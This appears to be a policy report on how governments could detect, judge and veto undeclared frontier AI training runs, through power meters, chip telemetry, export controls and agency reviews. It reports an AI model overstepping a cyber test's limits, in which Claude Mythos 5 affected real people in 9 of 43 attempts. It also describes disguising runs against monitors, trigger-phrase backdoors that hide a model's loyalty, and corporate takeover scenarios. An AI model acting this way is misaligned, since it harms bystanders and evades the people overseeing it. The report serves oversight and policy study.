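The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute recording. There are 288 of these in a day, so an honest site would cause about 2.9 false alarms a day (288 × 0.01). If the recordings were independent, the site would cause at least one false alarm on about 94% of days. Monitoring the estimated 140 GPT-4-class data centres would produce about 400 false alarms a day, and officials could hardly visit a site for each one.

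Kimpson and colleagues solve this by pooling the evidence. Their software compares each recording with 5,000 others that contain no large training run and calculates p, roughly the share of those that score at least as high. It then converts p into a measure of evidence:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

As new recordings come in, the software multiplies their e values together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. An ordinary recording with p = 0.5 has an e of 0.71, which lowers the product. A suspicious one with p = 0.01 has an e of 5, so it would take five of these in a row to trigger the alarm (5^5 = 3,125). Two recordings that outscore all 5,000 comparisons would also trigger it, so inspectors could catch an obvious run in ten minutes.

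When the researchers applied this rule to 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, it raised three false alarms, close to the intended rate of 0.1%. At the intended rate, 140 data centres would produce about one false alarm a week. The government would need a team to follow these up, but it could be fairly small.

Against the most successful concealment, pooling caught 44% of runs in the first hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. But for 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up over time. Inspectors would probably miss these with the same test even if they watched for months, so 87% is close to the most they could expect.

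All of these results depend on simulated data centres. The simulation of training draws on published measurements of real power use, but the researchers designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. An alarm also shows only a regular rhythm, which other kinds of work can produce. An AI company will usually have permission for some training, so inspectors who detect a run at its site still have to find out whether the government approved it.

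### Estimating the amount of hidden work

Because every operation uses energy, inspectors can use a company's electricity use to estimate how much computing it has done, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that this gives only a loose limit.

Some operations use much more energy than others, so an inspector who knows only the total energy can't tell whether a chip did a few energy-intensive operations or many that used less. On Nvidia's A100 chip, the researchers measured between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the number format. Even within a single 16-bit format, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two with the data.

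The researchers calculated the largest amount of hidden work that an inspector could not rule out from the energy total, as a share of the machine's capacity for its declared type of work. More declared work increases the inspector's uncertainty, because there is more energy to explain, but it also leaves less chip time for anything else. The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up about 42% of capacity. The last column of the table applies the results to the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, which has a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second.

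| What inspectors know besides total energy | Largest hidden share of capacity | Shortest time for hidden work to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 10 days |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 34 days |
| Also the type of hidden work and the state of the chips | 0.059 | 196 days |

The share can exceed one because chips perform some simpler kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared work. The first two rows are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume that hidden operations use as little energy as multiplying zeros, which would train nothing. In an experiment, however, the researchers did hide work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true limit in the first row is between 0.41 and 1.16.

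Inspectors can't yet achieve the lower figures. Re-running the declared work helps only if they know how fast the chips were running at the time, and no method of checking this from outside is ready for use. Without such a method, the limit stays at about one. The measurements also come from individual chips, and the researchers have not worked out the limit for a whole data centre. For now, a power meter is much better at detecting training than at measuring how much is taking place.

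### Monitoring individual chips

Sensors closer to the chips provide more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of training, inference and other work. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model only to the work that an operator might declare, in this case inference and idling. The model flags anything that looks different, so the inspector doesn't have to guess how a company might disguise a training run.

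On the test day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes among the declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that counted, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate may understate the rate during inference, because the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and ran declared inference for less than half an hour. The data are statistically consistent with up to about six false alarms an hour during inference. Even one every 8.8 hours would add up to about 270,000 a day across 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have to pool the evidence here as well.

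The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms when the company does it, so they notice the mistake. But if the recording contains training, the monitor can treat later training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, spread it over several days and then test the monitor with known training. The test should resemble the declared work as closely as a hidden run might, because a faulty monitor can still recognise ordinary training.

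An alarm shows inspectors only that a chip did something the company hadn't declared. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions and may turn out to be a mistake.

Chips also record their own power use, temperature, memory use and speed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that learned to recognise training from nine such readings, taken once a second. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The software classified the work correctly 98.2% of the time, but mistook about 3% of other work for training. It does not need access to a model's weights or data, so companies would have less reason to object that it exposes their secrets.

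The researchers then invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the software after each round. The retrained software recognised every disguise it had already encountered. In the hardest test, the researchers designed new disguises with full knowledge of how the previous version worked, and the software recognised between 43% and 87% of them. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips at once. That result is more relevant to a frontier model, which no company would train on a single chip, but the largest test used only eight chips.

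These results depend on the readings being genuine. A company that owns the chips controls the software that reports the readings, so inspectors would need security features that prevent the company from altering the readings or replacing the monitoring program. Kimpson's sensor avoids this problem because it belongs to the inspector and sits outside the chip.

### Cloud providers and employees

If a company rents its chips, the cloud provider could do some of the checking by confirming who the company is, recording how much computing it uses and reporting large jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites as a precedent President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, which called for American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

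Identity checks would add little for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose names every provider knows. Records of how they use the chips would be more useful. A provider could run Rahman and Tajdari's software on its own machines, where the customer has much less chance to tamper with the readings.

But each provider knows only about its own share of a customer's work, so officials would have to combine the records. A provider that has invested in the customer may also be reluctant to report it. If a company runs its own data centres, it has no outside provider that could report it.

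Employees can reveal what no instrument can measure, such as who ordered a training run and who will control the model. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up because they need no new technology. They are less sure how well these would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose that each person who knows about an undeclared run has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87% (1 − 0.99^200). If 20 know, it is 18%. Better protection or rewards for whistleblowers would help. If they raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one of the 20 reports the run would be 64%.

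The number of people who must know about an undeclared training run is probably falling, because AI now does much of the work at companies such as Anthropic. Some of the people who could still report one may also lack legal protection. Data centre technicians might notice an unexplained cluster, but they may work for a contractor, and SB 53 protects only certain employees of the developer.

### A known company and a hidden state project

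Baker and colleagues designed their system to work even against states determined to hide what they are doing. A company should be easier to watch. A state can keep a project secret by law, imprison people who talk about it and use its intelligence services to protect it. A company can sue a whistleblower, but the government can ban such suits. With the right laws, officials could also enter the company's buildings, question its staff under oath and compare its accounts with those of its chip suppliers and electricity companies, at least for sites within the country.

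In a company with thousands of employees, many people might also notice an undeclared training run. Some will leave to work for competitors, and others will have joined because they worry about the dangers of AI. A chief executive would find it hard to explain to all of them why the company had bought 100,000 extra chips but announced no model.

But an AI company also has better cover than a secret state project. If inspectors find a large, unexplained data centre full of AI chips in a country that has promised not to build one, they have strong evidence of a violation. An AI company has legitimate reasons to own such a data centre and train models there. Inspectors could easily find the site, but they would have to pick out one forbidden run among many legitimate ones, and power meters are weakest at that task.

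Whether a government can find an undeclared run therefore depends more on the size of the run than on the size of the company. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy many chips for weeks, and a government with a chip registry, reliable meters and protected whistleblowers would have a good chance of finding it. Without these, officials would depend mostly on what the company and its staff chose to tell them. Smaller runs are much harder to find. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that takes thousands of chips several months, partly because small amounts of computing can fall within the margin of error. Giving a model a secret loyalty might take only a few people and a small fraction of the company's chips, so in a company of 5,000, almost no one would know enough to report it.

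## Whether moving compute abroad escapes the veto

Most ways of exposing an undeclared training run depend on access to the site. Inspectors can get that access by law in their own country, but abroad they need the host government's permission. The home government also can't cut off the electricity or send in the police there. A company that expects its government to veto its next model might therefore train it abroad.

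Whether a company could legally avoid the veto by training abroad depends on how lawmakers word it. If the veto covers only training inside the country, a foreign run needs no approval. If it covers every run by a domestic company or its subsidiaries, the company breaks the law by training abroad without approval. The government then has to enforce the law through whatever it can still reach, such as the chips, the weights, the staff and directors, or the company's assets and customers.

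### Where the compute is and who owns it

The United States can reach more AI compute than any other government. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that the US has received 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%, counting its domestically made chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by researchers from Oxford and many other institutions, gave a similar earlier estimate of about 75% for the US, 15% for China and 5% for the EU.

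The memo's chart seems to include only part of the world's chips. It gives China the equivalent of 231,000 Nvidia H100s, while Epoch AI estimates that smugglers alone had brought in about 660,000 by the end of 2025. (An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, like the chips in the 100,000-chip cluster used as an example earlier.)

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) also held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most frontier AI developers depend on chips they rent, usually from American companies.

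About 18% of AI compute is in neither the US nor China. Epoch AI's figures imply very roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, because chips smuggled into China were about a third of China's total, and China has about a tenth of the world's. Third countries would therefore have 3 to 4 million. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need 100,000 H100-equivalents for about a month, but the chips in third countries are spread over many sites and owners, and most are already in use.

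Some of the largest plans for foreign sites are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American firms announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle were to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with 200 megawatts due in 2026. Stargate UAE would be about as large as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which had an estimated 946 megawatts in September 2026. G42 is building the site, so the American companies would be closer to tenants than owners.

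The chips for such a campus need American export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, 35,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days. The department could add a condition to future licences that bars tenants from starting a large training run without US approval. The war in Iran has also made the region less attractive. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

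### Four ways to move

A company can build its own data centre abroad, rent foreign compute, send its weights abroad for further training, or move its headquarters. The table shows what an American government could still use against the company.

| Move | Chips | Weights | Staff and directors | Assets and market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds its own data centre abroad | Export licence, but only before the chips leave | Export controls | Nearly all still within reach | Full hold |
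| Rents foreign compute | Strong hold if the landlord is American, weaker if only the chips are | Export controls | Nearly all still within reach | Full hold |
| Sends weights abroad for further training | Little, if the work needs few chips | Export controls, if officials learn of the transfer | Nearly all still within reach | Full hold |
| Moves its headquarters | Export licences for new chips | Weak once the weights have left | US citizens, and anyone who stays | Whatever remains in the country, and access to American customers |

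If an American company trains in its own data centre abroad, courts can still fine the parent company and officials can still question its directors. But the government has little control over the chips once they have left the country. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), written as advice to the Commerce Department, points out that nobody can monitor or halt the use of an ordinary chip after export. Unless a licence is built into the hardware, the government has to set its conditions before shipment.

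In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that tried to limit how much compute companies could move abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that a company with trusted status could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside a list of allied countries, and less than 7% in any single country off the list. The cap would have kept most of a company's compute within the government's reach, but it would not have prevented a training run abroad. A company with a million chips could have put almost 70,000 in one unlisted country, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

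**Rented compute** is easier to control, because the provider can restrict or end access at any time. The provider also knows how much compute each customer uses, since it bills them for it. An American provider has to obey American law even if its data centre is in Malaysia. If a customer splits a training run among several providers, each sees only its own part, so Heim and Egan want providers to share information about customers who approach the threshold.

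The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. Sending them abroad over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. The law can treat this transfer as an export. LawAI's legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that American export rules define "items" to include software and data. Even showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the US can count as an export.

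The Biden rule applied this to AI directly by controlling closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Even without that rule, the Commerce Department can still use export controls against particular models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. Export controls generally don't cover published software, so a company could avoid them by publishing its weights. But it would then lose the exclusive access that makes the model useful for seizing power.

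Further training abroad is probably the hardest of the four to stop. To give an approved model a secret loyalty, a company may need only a small group of chips for a few days. It could find those almost anywhere, and the government would have to detect the transfer of the model's files rather than the presence of a data centre.

Moving a company's legal headquarters abroad does little by itself to escape the veto, because its buildings, bank accounts and staff stay where they are. If the staff move too, the government still has some legal power over the Americans among them. According to LawAI, an existing rule requires "US persons" to get a licence before knowingly doing almost any work that would help certain foreign weapons programmes or chip production in China. Congress could extend this rule to unapproved training runs, making it an offence for an American engineer to work on one in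 Abu Dhabi.

The government's hold over staff is limited, because a rule for US persons would not cover many foreign researchers once they had left the US. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the US and China.

### Export controls and remote access

US export controls reach abroad because many countries depend on American chip designs. The rules can require a licence to ship a chip out of the US, to resell it from one foreign country to another, or to use it for a particular purpose. Officials can also notify a company in writing that a specific transaction needs a licence.

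The controls kept Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but until recently those companies could generally rent them in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo.

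The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

Neither part does much to restrict an American AI company. The first doesn't cover the company's own use of a foreign data centre, and the second excludes buyers headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. That exclusion does discourage one of the four moves, because a company that shifted its headquarters to Singapore would no longer qualify and would need a licence for chips it could previously have bought without one.

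The rule is most useful as a model for a training veto. It attaches a duty to chips in foreign data centres, and the duty depends on who the customer is. A similar rule could require a licence for any foreign data centre that provides significant compute for an unapproved training run, whatever the customer's nationality. The operator would need to know what the customer was doing, which is harder than finding out where the customer's parent company is based.

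Congress has also worked on remote access. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. The bill would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Because reporting would be voluntary, the bill would do little about providers reluctant to report a large customer.

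Large numbers of chips get past export controls. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled, with a median estimate of 660,000. It also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. But smugglers use small intermediaries and false paperwork, and a well-known American company would find it much harder to assemble 100,000 smuggled chips in one place and run them unnoticed.

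### Checking where chips are

Location checks would let the government detect when a chip had left its approved site. In the most demanding version, the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the location further.

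The Chip Security Act would require such checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and by July the bill was on its way into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected a final text in December and noted that the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements.

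In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the checks potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

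Even if the checks work perfectly, they would do little against an American company that trains abroad, because it only needs to hide what its chips compute, not where they are. The bill would also accept weaker evidence than a signal. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists periodic certifications by companies with American headquarters as one option, so the company under suspicion could vouch for its own chips. Inspections are another option, but Rehman points out that the text calls for "periodic" visits without requiring surprise ones.

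A location check also doesn't stop a chip from working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes a clause saying the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area). The clause was probably needed to win support, but it means a training veto enforced through chips would need a separate law.

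### Whether a company could move faster than the government

A new data centre takes time even under ideal conditions. The best-known fast build was in 2024, when Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 H100 chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days. That many chips need roughly 140 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. xAI had a building ready and brought in gas turbines for part of the power. Abroad, a company would also need export licences for the chips and a host willing to supply the electricity.

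The table adds a training run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, which takes 29 days at 40% utilisation.

| Starting point | Preparation | Time until the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| The company already has a suitable foreign data centre | Less than an hour to send weights, longer for data | About 29 days |
| It can rent the chips | Two weeks, as an assumption | About 43 days |
| It has to equip an existing building | 122 days, at xAI's pace | About 151 days |

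A run of 10^27 FLOP on the same cluster would take about 290 days, so the government has more time to react to larger runs.

Renting chips for one training run would cost far less than owning a leading cluster. Renting 100,000 chips for 29 days would cost about $210 million at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. Abecassis and colleagues projected the cost of owning a leading cluster at $5.7 billion for 2026 and $10.8 billion for 2027. Those figures may be too low, since Anthropic now spends almost $10 billion on computing in a single quarter. A leading company can afford either option, but it could rent the chips for one forbidden run without its shareholders noticing a large new investment.

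The government can act quickly if it already has the legal power. Its November rule took effect three days after the Commerce Department filed it, because the department used a procedure that skips the usual public consultation. Preparing the 132-page text must have taken much longer. The department also gave companies with pending or ongoing chip sales 90 days to get licences. If a training veto included the same grace period, a company could complete the rented run in the table twice before it ended.

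Officials can also leave a gap open for a long time. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Biden rule in May 2025, overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies could obtain chips until guidance in 2026 tied the controls to the parent company's nationality. An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked entities in that time, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

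A company that started moving compute abroad only after a refusal would probably fail, because construction takes at least four months and the government could block its chip shipments during that time. It would have a much better chance if it had built or rented the foreign capacity years earlier for ordinary business. The government therefore has its best opportunity to stop the company when it licenses the chips, long before the company applies for approval of the training run.

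### What the host country wants

A country that hosts the data centre might help the company escape the veto, because it would gain investment, construction work and a share in an industry that it couldn't build alone. Singapore's government began to study the consequences of the November rule when Washington announced it. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end the data centre boom in South-east Asia. A government that fears such a loss may be reluctant to enforce another country's rules strictly. But it also needs more American chips, and it would put those shipments at risk if it sheltered a company that had defied a US refusal.

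Some host countries want their own AI compute as well as foreign investment. Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle-sized economies have to choose between depending on American or Chinese AI and falling behind. They want these countries to pool their resources and train their own frontier models, using as little compute owned by foreign companies as possible. The EU planned five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, enough for each to match the cluster in the example. But an American chief executive would be unlikely to escape supervision by moving training to a public partnership set up to protect its members' sovereignty.

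A host government can also stop the company. It controls the power supply and the roads to the site, and its police could seize the chips and weights. It therefore has a practical veto even if its laws don't mention training. A company that moves to avoid needing one government's approval ends up needing another's, and the new government may have fewer courts or newspapers to restrain what it asks for in return. It might demand a copy of the model or a say in how the company uses it.

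A company planning to seize power could find a sympathetic host government more useful than a remote site with cheap electricity, because the government has soldiers, diplomats and an intelligence service, which the company lacks. But the host could betray the company, and the alliance might increase the host state's power more than the company's.

### Relocation as a threat

An American company's threat to leave would probably be empty. Most of the world's AI compute would stay behind, along with the company's largest customers and much of its staff. The company also couldn't get enough chips from elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

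Leaving the US would also make it harder for a company to seize power there. Many routes to power depend on supplying the government, becoming essential to the economy or influencing elections from inside the country. A company that had moved to escape American law would lose its defence contracts and attract the attention of intelligence agencies.

But the threat can work even if the company never carries it out. Suppose officials would value stopping a takeover at 1,000 on some scale but see only a 1% chance that a particular run would lead to one. Refusing the run is then worth 10 to them. If they value keeping the company at 100, they will approve the run once the company convinces them that there is more than a 10% chance it will leave if they refuse.

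The company could also make the smaller and more believable threat of building its next data centre in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas. Carrying out the threat would do the company little harm, and a governor or senator would notice the lost jobs.

Concern about relocation already affects advice on AI policy, even from people who favour controls. In 2023 Heim and Egan advised against a blanket ban on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers, partly because customers might move to less regulated countries and cloud companies might shift their business to foreign entities. Their concern was reasonable, but is weaker when the US controls the chips those foreign providers use. Their advice shows how a government might narrow a rule before any company has threatened to leave.

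The threat is probably most effective while lawmakers are still deciding what a veto should cover. The danger is then hypothetical and the lost investment is easy to picture, so a company might win a higher threshold or an exemption for foreign subsidiaries. Once officials have strong evidence that a particular run is part of a takeover plan, refusing it matters far more than keeping the company, and the threat becomes much less effective.

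Other governments are in a much weaker position than the US. If the EU alone had a training veto, an American company could keep training at home, where most of its chips already are. European officials could exclude the resulting model from their market, but the company could sell a smaller, approved model in Europe and keep the larger one for its own use in California.

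## Whether the government can inspect and judge what companies do

Once a company applies for permission to train a model, officials know about the run and have to decide whether to allow it. To guard against a corporate power grab, they would need to judge how capable the model will be, who will be able to use it, and whether anyone at the company could give it a secret loyalty. They can roughly estimate the model's capability from the planned compute, but can learn almost nothing from it about the people who will control the model.

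### What officials would have to decide

Any judgement about a model's capability before training is a forecast. It has to cover both the model and its harness (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks), since a good harness can help a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, made this point about harnesses in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The harness may not exist yet when a company applies.

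The US government has had trouble keeping up even with finished models. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the government had more than a year of warnings about AI that can carry out big cyberattacks alone, but was still largely unprepared when Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived. The White House hurriedly set up a task force. Weeks after Mythos came out, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to it. This was partly a failure to prepare rather than to predict, but a training veto would require officials to act on a prediction.

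When forecasts are uncertain, an agency must choose between refusing many harmless runs and approving some dangerous ones. Suppose each new generation of models gains 10 points on a capability scale, and the legal limit is 100. If forecasts made before training have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, a model with a forecast of 95 has a 16% chance of exceeding the limit. To keep that chance below about 2.5%, officials would have to refuse every run with a forecast above 90, a generation short of the limit. Companies would complain, with some justification, that most of the refused models would have been legal.

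Access is also hard to judge, because an application can only list who the company plans to let use the model, and a chief executive could change the permissions minutes after getting approval. Officials would want to know who can use versions without safeguards, who reads the usage logs, and whether anyone can switch the logging off. They could make the answers conditions of approval, but somebody would then have to check compliance through access records and interviews for as long as the company kept the weights.

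Officials would also need a legal standard to apply. OpenAI's proposed federal framework would require government tests before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology found that it uses "severe risk" throughout without defining it. The institute compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, for which officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. "An unacceptable risk that the company will seize power" would be harder to define, and a company could challenge any refusal based on it.

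### Looking for a secret loyalty

Before training, there is no model to test for a secret loyalty, so officials can only ask how easily someone could plant such a loyalty. They could check who can add training data, whether a second person has to approve each change, and whether the company keeps records that its leaders can't alter.

After training, testers can put the model in many situations and look for favouritism. If the loyalty shows in a fraction q of the test situations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is:

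P(seen) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If an AI's hidden loyalty shows in one situation in 1,000, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it in 3,000 tests. If it shows in one in a million, they need 3 million tests for the same chance. Someone could also hide the loyalty by making it depend on a secret phrase. A list of 10,000 words gives 10^24 possible six-word phrases, so testers would practically never guess the right one.

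Inspectors would do better to examine the model's internal workings and training data. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. The experiment suggests that an agency would need far more than a customer's access. But the teams knew there was something to find, and Anthropic wanted to learn from the exercise. A chief executive who gave a model a secret loyalty would be trying to defeat the auditors, and might decide what data they received.

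False alarms would be a problem too, because most models are probably clean. Let one model in 100 have a secret loyalty, and let a test catch 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of clean models. The chance that a flagged model really has a loyalty is then:

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.14

Officials would have to decide whether a 14% chance of a loyalty justified stopping a model that may have cost billions of dollars. A clean result would be more useful, lowering the estimated chance from 1% to about 0.2%. But it would apply only to the weights the testers examined, so the agency would have to record a digital fingerprint of those weights, check that the company was running the same ones, and test again after every update.

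Companies have published little on this danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of the summer, argues that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. That category, in which someone gives a model harmful aims on purpose, is close to secret loyalty. The argument takes up less than a page of the roughly 60-page section on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The section also includes Claude's two-page review of the assessment, but that review would be worthless if someone had planted a loyalty in Claude.

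### The agencies' staff, money and powers

Three public bodies do most of the official testing of frontier models in the West: CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 33, estimated from its budget | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks |
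| Money | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | As a share of state spending, equal to $850 million in the US | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Access to models | By agreement with companies, often with safeguards reduced or removed | By agreement with companies, sometimes with safeguards disabled | Can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code |
| Strongest power over a company | None of its own | None of its own | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and removal of a model from the EU market |

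CAISI's staff figure is an estimate based on IFP's cost model, which assumes about $350,000 a year for a technical employee's salary and associated costs, and adds about 30% for other overheads, contractors and compute. At those rates, $15 million pays for 33 people. IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, enough for about 185 people, to do the work that the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. The plan doesn't include approving training runs.

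The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's regular funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish CAISI in law, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year.

Even that is tiny compared with what the companies spend. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September, or about $109 million a day, so CAISI's funding for all of fiscal 2026 would have covered a little over three hours of it. The comparison exaggerates the government's disadvantage, because testing a model takes much less compute than training one. The Institute for Security and Technology considers expert staff the tighter limit. IFP's model uses a salary of $195,200, and the best AI researchers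 can earn many times that in industry, so an agency that hires quickly under special rules can still lose its staff to the companies they inspect.

CAISI gets useful access to companies' models. According to NIST (2026), under agreements announced in May, developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards, and experts from across government can take part in the tests, including in classified settings. With reduced safeguards, testers can find abilities that the safeguards in a public version would block. But the agreements are voluntary, so a company planning to seize power could withhold the model it intended to use.

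Outsiders also have trouble checking the government's work. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter asking the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House planned to keep its framework for vetting models secret from all but a select group of companies. The government has good reason to keep some results secret, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But if outsiders can't read an assessment, they can't point out when officials have overlooked who controls the model.

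The effect of a small staff depends on whether a company can go ahead when officials run out of time. As the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in June, OpenAI's framework would constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI could finish its tests before the deadline. A training veto could instead make the company wait for an answer, but lawmakers often set deadlines for permits, and a company would have a strong case for a deadline here.

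Suppose a proper review takes ten people three months. An agency of 33 could complete about 13 reviews a year if its staff did nothing else. If five leading developers each applied for six training runs a year, the agency would receive 30 applications. If applications succeeded automatically at the deadline, 17 of the 30 would go ahead without a proper review. With no deadline, those 17 would still be waiting at year's end, and the agency would be under great pressure to shorten its reviews. An agency of 185 could complete 74 reviews a year, so it could handle all 30 applications and still have time to investigate suspicious cases.

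The institute suggests giving a late agency a limited extension instead of granting permission automatically. It also questions the plan to build a network of licensed private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers and government staff could examine them directly. That is a good argument for a training veto, which needs a few very skilled teams more than a large bureaucracy. Government staff could also use classified intelligence about a company's foreign contacts or its dealings with the armed forces.

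### What outsiders have found inside the companies

Outside testers have found serious problems when companies give them access to their models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards disabled, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The UK institute running the test had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, which it no longer does. Its staff detected the behaviour and published a report, but the test exposed outsiders to a risk that better isolation would have avoided.

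METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. The company argued that the risk of its models sabotaging its work was very low but not negligible. METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research.

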